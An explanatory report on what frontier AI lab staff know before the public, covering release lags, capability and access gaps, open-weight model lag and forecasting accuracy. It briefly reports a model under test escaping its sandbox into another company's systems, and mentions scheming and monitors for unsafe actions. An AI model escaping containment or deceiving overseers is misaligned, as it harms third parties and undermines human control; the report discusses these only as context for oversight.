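# What frontier AI labs know before everyone else, and how competition and faster deployment change it

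## Why do a lab's staff know about a new model before the public?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its employees usually have access to models that nobody else can use yet, and they see unpublished test results, training methods and safety records. An employee with access to these models or this information is an insider. Everyone else is an outsider, including independent researchers, government officials and the staff of rival labs.

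Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a relationship knows things the other side needs in order to judge it. The seller of a used car knows its history and the buyer does not, but the buyer can at least have a mechanic inspect it. Outsiders mostly have no equivalent check on an AI model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, developers know which data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this stays undisclosed. An outside group cannot check by building its own copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The gap is wider for models still inside the lab. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems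 exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

### From pretraining to public release

To build a new model, a lab first collects and filters an enormous amount of text, images and other material. It then pretrains the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet a usable product. At this point, the people who know about it are those working on the training run and those who allocated the chips. Labs have reason to keep even the existence of a run secret. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details of how a lab divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release.

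Post-training makes the base model useful. Staff train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. These researchers see abilities appear from one version to the next, so they are the first who can tell whether the new model is much better than the old one.

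OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the process of developing and releasing a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI tightened its rules after an incident in July, when a model under test got out of its isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is one company's account of its own procedures. It is good evidence of the order in which people get to see a model, but much weaker evidence of how long each stage takes or how other labs divide the process.

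During OpenAI's research stage, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and trains without live internet access. Researchers with access sometimes use it in ways that no ordinary customer will. In *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI's own example of 10,000 AI agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a notoriously hard question in mathematics. A researcher who has watched that run knows something about what the model can do that a test score would not convey. OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, while admitting that documentation as rigorous as aviation's remains an aspiration.

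The next stage is internal deployment, which means putting a model to work inside the lab that built it, whether or not others can use it. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. One of these tests replays records of past work in Codex, the company's coding tool. Employees can then use the model for their ordinary jobs, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. At this point the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Employees who didn't make the model now learn about it by using it, and what they notice in daily work informs the decision on release.

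*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment more narrowly, counting a system only if it is available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues reject that restriction because it leaves out models that a lab uses for sensitive work and also offers to customers. Their objection is a good one, because a model can go on writing a lab's training code after the lab starts to sell it. The narrower definition is still useful because it draws attention to systems that no outsider can examine. Stix and colleagues add that the internal version of a model may have different safeguards, tools and permissions from the version customers get under the same name.

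Safety testing continues throughout this process and intensifies before release. OpenAI runs further evaluations, reviews alerts from the period of staff use, and has outside parties test its most capable models, so a few outsiders see a model early. Those who work most closely with a lab are embedded evaluators, independent examiners who work inside it with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations in this role: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessment protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and the timing of publication.

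The public may also hear something while a model is still being tested. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top tier of cyberattack capability in the company's safety rules. Readers learned this one finding but could not try the model themselves.

A lab may next choose a limited release, giving access only to selected outside organisations. OpenAI runs two vetted-access programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, which offer strong capabilities to specialists while keeping those capabilities from likely attackers. Such a programme can come before a public release, run alongside one or replace it. The chosen users learn what the model can do in their own field, but they learn little from using it about how the lab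 trained it.

Once a model is publicly released, practically anyone who signs up or pays can use it. OpenAI publishes a "system card" with performance and safety results, and outsiders can then run their own tests. 日本時事新聞 describes how OpenAI combines information from many accounts to look for people who misuse its models, so even after release the company knows things about how they are used that no single customer could.

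Some models are never released. According to OpenAI, the main cause of the July incident was an internal research model that the company had no plans to release. Outsiders know about the model because the incident was reported.

### The head start a lab needs and the head start it chooses

Part of the delay is unavoidable. A lab must finish a model before selling it, and tests of an early version may not hold for the finished one because post-training changes how a model behaves. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary otherwise worried about secrecy, says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies undergoing safety testing, evaluation and refinement, and calls this a good thing. Stricter testing makes the wait longer. OpenAI says it has delayed some models because they were not yet up to its safety standards, and it names GPT-6.1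 Astra as one of them.

The rest of the delay is deliberate. A model that can do the work of a software engineer or a researcher would also help the lab's competitors, and AI Frontiers asks why a company would sell them the means to catch up. It cites "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data for its engineers, as an example of a tool kept in-house.

Release also exposes a model to distillation, in which another model is trained on its outputs. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by state-of-the-art ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it does not by itself put a rival ahead of the leader, but it lets the rival copy part of the leader's ability cheaply. The rival needs the model's outputs to do this, so it cannot start while the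 lab keeps the model internal.

Trade secrets mostly concern how the lab made the model, and the lab can keep them after launch. Companies have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, including intellectual property and security, but their silence can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A company can also delay the launch until it has enough chips to serve its customers, or until a rival's announcement has passed.

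The delay a lab needs before releasing a model is hard to separate in practice from the delay it chooses. The lab decides how much testing to do, which affects how long testing takes, and it can keep testing while it holds the model back for commercial reasons. An outsider who sees only the launch date can't tell how much of the delay was needed for testing.

### What insiders know

Access to the model itself is only part of the advantage. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the rest in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He separates knowledge of what models can do, knowledge of how labs train them and knowledge of how a company handles safety. (He values the whole package, for somebody as well connected as he is, at about two and a half months of foresight.)

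Of the things insiders learn first, a model's capabilities become public soonest. Insiders can try a model before release, or talk to a colleague who has, while outsiders wait for an announcement. Most of that lead disappears at release, and a lab can remove some of it earlier by publishing test results. Early access also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it.

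Training knowledge includes the mix of data, the algorithms and the amount of computing power. It can stay secret after a release, because using a model does not reveal how the lab built it. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which concern how best to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, before Google DeepMind published them. These secrets tend to come out through papers and through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose developers often explain much of their method. Shlegeris doubts that the labs have many such secrets left, because open-weight models are not far behind, although he concedes that distillation makes them look closer in method than they are.

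How a company handles safety is the hardest of these subjects to follow from outside. Insiders know which problems arise when the lab tries to make a model behave, and how the lab responds. They know how it does "character training", the shaping of a model's personality and values, which labs have published very little about. They may also know how long internal models work without human direction, and what share of those models' changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose both.

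Some of this knowledge is not secret in the usual sense, because staff gain it by working beside managers and seeing how seriously they take evidence of a misbehaving model and how well they make decisions under pressure. It is unclear how much difference inside knowledge makes. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their view of the danger that models pursue goals their makers did not intend, while others said it had not changed their view much. After a model is released, outsiders can test it but still cannot see how the company came to trust it.

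### Who inside knows what

No employee knows everything the lab knows. Labs compartmentalize some information, so a person who prepares training data may never see the results of a safety test. Shlegeris estimates that being a technical employee "probably closes more than half" of the information gap between an outside researcher like himself and the company's chief executive. If his guess is roughly right, an ordinary researcher at a lab still lacks a substantial part of what the chief executive knows.

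Outsiders mostly don't know how labs set up these compartments. Charnock and colleagues propose that each lab disclose roughly how many employees can use its internal models, how senior they are and whether access is tiered. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers based on what a person's work requires, possibly with security clearance. These proposals are not evidence that labs already operate this way.

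Fewer people at a lab make decisions about a new model than use it, so an engineer may work with the model every day but have no part in deciding when to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Any OpenAI employee may still propose a safety incident for public disclosure, and the advisory group decides if people disagree about publishing it.

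A lab's staff are outsiders to other labs. They hear rumours, and Shlegeris says he often gets good gossip about one company from friends at another, but rumours are unreliable. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step in writing, and he has heard that its staff wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most people expected, including, by his account, most employees of American labs.

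### Release lag, capability gap and access gap

A lab's lead can be measured in time, ability or access, and the answers can differ widely. For example, an invented lab called Tarn finishes pretraining a model, Tarn 5, on 1 December. Employees start using it on 1 March, a few security companies get it on 1 April, and the public gets it on 1 June. Until then, the best model on public sale anywhere is Tarn 4, which can handle software jobs that would take a skilled person one day. Tarn 5 can handle jobs that would take two days.

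The release lag is the calendar time between a model's first internal deployment and its public release. For Tarn 5 it is three months. Counting from the end of pretraining would give six months, and counting from the limited release would give two, so any figure for the delay needs a stated starting point. For example, the roughly seven months that Shlegeris cites for GPT-4 run from the end of pretraining. Even counting from the first internal deployment can understate how long some staff have known about a model. If a few Tarn researchers had been trying the model in a sandbox since February, they would have had a month's head start on their colleagues.

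The capability gap is how much more the best internal model can do than the best public one at the same moment. On 15 April it is the difference between two-day jobs and one-day jobs. If Tarn has nothing newer, the gap closes with the release on 1 June. But if employees receive Tarn 6, which can handle four-day jobs, on 15 May, the June release only narrows the gap, because the public moves up to two-day jobs when staff already have a model that can handle four-day jobs. If a rival had begun selling a model as good as Tarn 5 in early April, the capability gap on 15 April would have been zero, even though Tarn's release lag would still have been three months.

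The access gap is the difference between what insiders and outsiders can do with models, including differences due to safeguards, price and usage caps. If we ignore Tarn 6, everyone has the same model on 2 June, so the capability gap is zero. The access gap is still large, because a subscriber can start only 20 long jobs a week and the model refuses much security work, while a Tarn employee can run 500 jobs at once, for free and with fewer refusals.

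Real labs don't necessarily differ from their customers in all of these ways. According to 日本時事新聞, the models OpenAI's staff use have the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public versions. The access gap for an ordinary OpenAI employee may therefore come less from looser safeguards than from the company code and systems the model can reach.

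## How much is inside information worth?

Buck Shlegeris based his estimate of about 2.5 months on a thought experiment he published in May 2026. He imagines choosing between a job at a frontier lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information an employee there would normally get, and a crystal ball. The ball shows him today whatever he would otherwise know some number of months from now, including published research, news and industry gossip. His estimate is how far ahead the ball would have to see for him to be indifferent between the two.

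This number is closer to an exchange rate between two sets of information than to the delay before the public learns what staff know. The crystal ball covers the whole industry while the job covers mainly one company, so an employee who hears about a new model five months early might still rate the job no higher than a ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. The job also includes facts that never become public, which the ball would not show however far ahead it reached.

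Shlegeris counts only what would help him make AI development go well. A rival lab would value the same job very differently. He also leaves out other benefits of the job, such as using the newest models to speed up research.

The evidence behind the figure is thin, and he says he is not very sure of it. It is his own median guess, close to the median view of the lab employees he has asked, but he does not say how many he asked or where they worked. He is also an unusual outsider, because he talks to researchers at frontier labs all the time. Those he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while others occasionally tell him what look like important commercial secrets. Someone without these contacts would probably need a crystal ball that sees further, because the job would teach them more and each month of their own future would show them less.

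### What staff learn, and how useful it is

Shlegeris ranks three areas of knowledge but does not give a number of months for any of them. He puts safety practice first, including how a company prevents misuse. He would particularly like to know how labs combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. That would help him judge the risk of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. He also wants to know how far he can trust particular people at a company, but an employee who has watched managers at one lab react to bad news has learned little about the managers at another.

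In his ranking, knowledge of what models can do comes second. OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 for months before the public did, but he thinks leads this long have become rare. Outsiders can also learn the main facts about a model they cannot use. For example, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos a month after it started using the model internally, though it had no plans at the time to release it.

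Even people who know a model well may not foresee how the public will respond to it. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised its own developers, and it surprised Shlegeris, though he had already talked to chatbots built on language models. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, surprised staff at American labs because private knowledge of their own companies did little to help them judge a foreign rival. Both cases favour the crystal ball, which would have shown DeepSeek's results and the public's response to ChatGPT.

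Algorithms and model architecture come last. Shlegeris thinks no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, matters for understanding whether models will pursue the goals their developers intend. He makes exceptions for a few other technical discoveries. Knowing the Chinchilla scaling laws earlier would have helped outsiders predict progress. He thinks OpenAI's staff also learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains. OpenAI's early work on training models to reason in writing turned out to matter a great deal for both capabilities and safety.

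All of this is now fairly public, but he would still like to know how labs train their best reasoning models. Rewarding a model for a final answer that looks good may also change the written reasoning before it. That reasoning would then be a less reliable guide for researchers who read it to find out what the model is doing.

For now, Shlegeris believes he learns enough from outside the labs to make reasonable decisions. His claim is only about his own work, and it could be true even if labs hold secrets worth a great deal to their competitors.

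### What the estimate may leave out

Several commenters on the essay thought it missed part of the job's value. One argued that reading a lab's private information is worth less than running experiments there, or questioning colleagues who have run them. Some of this falls outside the estimate, since Shlegeris excludes using new models for research. But the result of an employee's own experiment is private information too, and the employee can design the experiment to answer their exact question. With the crystal ball, Shlegeris sees only what he would have learned anyway. So 2.5 months is probably too low for a researcher who spends the day on experiments.

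Working at a lab may also make it harder to judge what others can do. Staff who are sure that only their company knows how to produce some ability may ignore outside work on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups they knew about. The surprise over DeepSeek V3 fits this, but most outsiders were surprised too, so it does not show that insiders judged rivals any worse. OpenAI's staff made the opposite mistake when they assumed that rivals already knew about training models to reason.

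Another commenter thought some of the most useful private knowledge is years old by the time a model comes out. People inside a lab work on ideas long before the lab knows whether they will succeed, and the commenter found that work a much better signal than Twitter posts. If that is right, 2.5 months looks low for anyone trying to predict where AI is going. But the commenter acknowledged that many of these ideas fail and some important ones get neglected. Outsiders later hear mostly about the ideas that worked, which makes early knowledge look more predictive than it was. A fair test would need a list of everything a lab's staff took seriously in, say, 2023, including the projects that failed.

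Readers also disagreed about character training, Shlegeris's main example of hidden safety practice. One wondered why companies would guard it, since it seems less commercially sensitive than methods that make models more capable, and the moral case for publishing it is stronger. Another replied that it is already fairly open. OpenAI writes about its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about the characters its models take on and worked on an open implementation. This weakens the example but doesn't refute it. The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not how the company trains for it, and an open implementation may differ from what a lab does with its own best model.

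The hardest objection to answer concerns trade secrets. One commenter had the impression that labs have kept many secrets from the public, and that far more leaks from one lab to another than from the labs to open-weight developers. Yet open-weight models are not far behind, which is Shlegeris's main reason for thinking that the labs have few important secrets. The commenter saw three possible explanations: distillation may contribute more to open-weight models' performance than Shlegeris implies, those models may be worse than they look, or the secrets may not matter much.

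### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a lab's unpublished methods were decisive, developers without them should stay far behind unless they could copy the results some other way. The lag of open-weight models therefore puts a rough limit on how much secret methods are worth.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose parameters the public cannot download, by four months on average. They used an index that combines results from many benchmark tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

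The test for catching up was lenient. An open-weight model passed if its recalculated score came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamples of the benchmark results. Requiring it to have the higher estimated score outright raised the lag to six months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, had found an average lag of three months.

Even a six-month estimate may understate how far open-weight models lag. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their makers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Faulty set-ups at the outside companies that host open-weight models for private tests may account for some of the difference.

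The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Launch-day figures therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are for most of the time between launches.

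The lag also varies by skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones. For cyberattack skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Alexander Barry's estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range.

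The choice of benchmarks can double the estimate of how long open-weight models took to match a closed one. By Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview when it came out in January 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran different benchmarks for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and R1 still fell well short on these. By their count, open-weight models caught up only in May 2025, with an updated R1, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

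Cloutier and colleagues also found that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each generation of models. In the latest generation, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. For their own daily work, they still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

Distillation distorts all of these figures because it spreads a model's abilities while the method behind them stays secret. Shlegeris points out that open-weight developers also have less computing power and worse data. This distorts the figures in the opposite direction, because some lag would remain even if the labs published every method. None of the measurements separates the two effects.

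They also count only from the closed model's public release. OpenAI had kept o1 secret for about ten months before releasing it, and SemiAnalysis measured another eight and a half months before open-weight developers caught up. That puts them about a year and a half behind OpenAI's first version, although that version may have been weaker than the one it released.

The figures suggest that outsiders rarely need more than about ten months after launch to reach a similar test score, even when the method is secret. This supports Shlegeris's low ranking of algorithms, but the figures don't measure the knowledge he values most. A rival can match Claude at programming without knowing how Anthropic's managers responded to a worrying safety test.

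### Do insiders make better forecasts?

People with valuable inside information about AI ought to be better at predicting its progress. The best recent evidence is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which reviews 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

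This apparent win for the insiders may not come from inside information. Company leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and anyone who always predicts it will look well informed when progress is fast. Todd's judgment of them is also a rule of thumb, whereas the forecasting panel he joined gave numerical answers to set questions.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, lists some of the leaders' failed predictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site tracks only the most prominent predictions and has settled just five, so its hit rate means little, but these three predictions all set dates that were too early, as Todd's rule would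 suggest.

The size of the outsiders' errors is a bigger problem for the insider explanation. In forecasts he began making in August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Seeing 2.5 months ahead would hardly have reduced errors this large.

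Todd traces his errors to his handling of public information. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he was not sure this would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also overlooked that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, without joining a lab, and his forecasts improved.

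Other outsiders did well too. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts, according to Todd. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Kokotajlo was not purely an outsider, because he had worked at OpenAI, but he left before he helped write the scenario. On this evidence, willingness to believe the public trend mattered more than access to private information.

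Insiders have a clearer advantage on questions that the lab decides, such as a release date. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts on the betting site Polymarket wagered that the company would release a new model by 13 December. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of them made over $13,000 in total. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the winners had inside information.

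OpenAI has since fired an employee who used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. OpenAI did not say what the employee had bet on. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions around OpenAI events since March 2023, with suspicious trades tied to the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5. The dismissal is good evidence that at least one employee traded on inside knowledge, but we can still only suspect that staff have bet on release dates.

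### What a survey of staff would have to ask

Shlegeris would like somebody to survey lab employees properly. The survey would first have to specify which outsiders employees should compare themselves with. An employee's estimate of how many months of foresight their job gives them will depend on whether they picture a researcher with friends at every lab or an official who reads only published papers. The survey would also have to specify what the information is for, because knowledge that would transform a rival's training run may be useless to someone studying safety.

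Respondents should then give separate figures for safety practice, model capabilities and algorithms. They should also say how much of what they know they expect never to become public. If most of the value is in that knowledge, a figure in months is misleading, because an outsider could not get it by waiting. If inside information has changed an employee's view of the risks, the survey could also ask what that employee now does differently.

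The most informative respondents would be people who had recently joined or left a lab. Someone who joined three months ago can still remember what they believed before, and someone who has just left can tell how quickly their knowledge becomes outdated. The sample would need to include people from several labs and levels of seniority, because labs keep many employees from seeing the most sensitive material. It should also include people outside any one researcher's circle of friends.

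Relying on memory is a weakness, because people tend to remember the secrets that turned out to matter. The organisers could reduce this problem by choosing a list of now-public events in advance, including some that surprised the labs, and asking each person when they first heard of each one. They could then compare the answers with the dates the events became public.

A stronger test would have employees and well-informed outsiders forecast the same events, with the forecasts sealed until the outcomes were known. This would measure the employees' advantage directly, at least for questions with clear outcomes. But an employee's confident forecast can reveal a secret, so the labs would have to consent, and the organisers could publish only combined results after a delay.

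## How long have labs held models before releasing them?

Shlegeris thinks head starts as long as those OpenAI's staff had with GPT-4 and o1 have become rare. The public record loosely fits that view but is too incomplete to confirm it. Launch dates are public, but labs rarely publish when pretraining ended or when their staff began using a model.

The table gives the known dates for ten models. An empty cell means the date is unknown. No model has dates for both its first internal deployment and its public release, so a true release lag can't be calculated for any of them.

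| Model | End of pretraining | First internal deployment | First public disclosure | Limited release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | | 14 March 2023 | | 14 March 2023 |
| o1 | | | 22 November 2023 (press report on Q*) | | 12 September 2024 (preview version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | early 2024 (approximate) | | 20 June 2024 | | 20 June 2024 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | | | 19 July 2025 | | |
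| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 (leak) | 7 April 2026 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | 9 June 2026 | | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 1 September 2026 | | 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | planned for the following days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 9 November 2026 | | 9 November 2026 |
| The Claude behind the Riemann proof | | before 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | | none by 5 December 2026 |

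### The record before 2025

Some of the longest waits were among the earliest. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version. It released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months later. The company published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and kept a waiting list for the model until November 2021. Both waits were public, so outsiders knew roughly what the models could do before they could use them.

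GPT-4 was different because OpenAI kept quiet about it until launch. The company finished training it in August 2022 and released it to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, hence the figure of about seven months. OpenAI gave only the month training ended, so the exact gap is between 195 and 225 days.

Many people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft added an early version to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and confirmed this only five weeks later. Most software developers could not build GPT-4 into their own products until 6 July. The wait from the end of August 2022 was therefore a little over five months, six and a half months or ten months, depending on who counts as the public.

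The work behind OpenAI's o1 first became public through a leak on 22 November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery called Q*. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public model from this line of work, on 12 September 2024, 295 days (nearly ten months) after the first report.

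That number probably overstates how long OpenAI held back a finished model. According to Reuters' sources, Q* could do only grade-school mathematics, while OpenAI reported that o1 scored among the top 500 American students on an olympiad qualifying exam. The company presumably spent much of the interval turning a promising method into a useful model. Its staff had a head start of ten months or more, but it consisted mostly of knowing that the method worked.

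Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned in passing in late January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and an upgraded model under the same name on 22 October. Amodei did not specify which one he meant, or whether "training" included post-training. The wait between training and release was about two to five months if he meant the June model and six to nine if he meant the October one.

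### The mathematics olympiad model

In July 2025, OpenAI announced an experimental model that it did not intend to release soon. The model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It worked without tools, under the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours per session, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. LatestLY's *OpenAI IMO Achievement* reproduces the 19 July announcement by Greg Brockman, the company's president.

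Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote in a post reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that the model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Wei added that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon, but nothing with this level of mathematical ability "for several months".

Sam Altman and a researcher at OpenAI gave slightly different forecasts of the wait before release. Altman wrote "many months" in a post that a commenter quoted on Redwood Research's blog. The commenter inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. Jerry Tworek, the researcher, thought a release was possible by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

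GPT-5 came out on 7 August, 19 days after the announcement. Outsiders therefore knew that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than its newest public one. While GPT-4 was secret, they had not known that OpenAI had a better model than those it had released.

The end of the wait is harder to date, because the model itself, its level of ability and the method behind it could each have reached the public at a different time. The olympiad model was a research experiment, and OpenAI may never have released it in that form. Altman expected its techniques to go into later models. Some of them had arguably reached the public already, because Tworek said that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI announced the same week, came from the same reinforcement learning system. The agent used an earlier version of that system with an older base model.

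### The releases of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with an exact date for its first internal deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable. Before giving it to staff widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage internal systems, which the company had never done for an earlier model.

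The public first heard of the model through a leak on 26 March. Anthropic gave selected organisations access on 7 April, 42 days after deploying the model internally, which is somewhat longer than the month Shlegeris mentioned. Anthropic decided against a public release because of the model's hacking abilities, so no release lag can be calculated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, describes a new model. Fable 5 has the same trained parameters as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only trusted partners can use. Neither is Mythos Preview, so the 105 days from 24 February to Fable 5's release are not a release lag for Mythos Preview.

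The 105 days are still a rough guide to how long the public waited for that level of ability. Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of cyberattack skill, and Fable 5 performs much like Mythos 5 except when its safeguards send a request to an older, weaker model. So the public got a model of roughly the same class as Mythos Preview for most purposes, though not for hacking, about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

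Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions that some customers had Fable 5 before the launch, but gives no date. Public access stopped on 12 June, three days after it began, because of a US government directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

The best clue to how long Anthropic held Fable 5.1 is the model's knowledge cutoff, the approximate point at which its training data ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the cutoff as June 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 1 September. If some of the training data dates from June, training cannot have ended before then, so at most about three months passed between the end of training and the release. The release lag could still be longer than that, because staff may have used an early version while training continued.

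Anthropic's engineers also used Fable 5.2 before its release on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that prerelease versions helped them complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The model also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The announcement does not give the date when staff began using the model.

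OpenAI told the public an unusual amount about GPT-6 Astra before launching it. It first disclosed the model on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyberattack capability. OpenAI was already training and testing the model by then. On 3 September, 27 days after the disclosure, it gave Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

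Some of those days were deliberate delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company put off parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI still had many of its internal Astra workloads on hold until they met stricter security rules. Counting from the first internal use would therefore include time when some staff had lost access.

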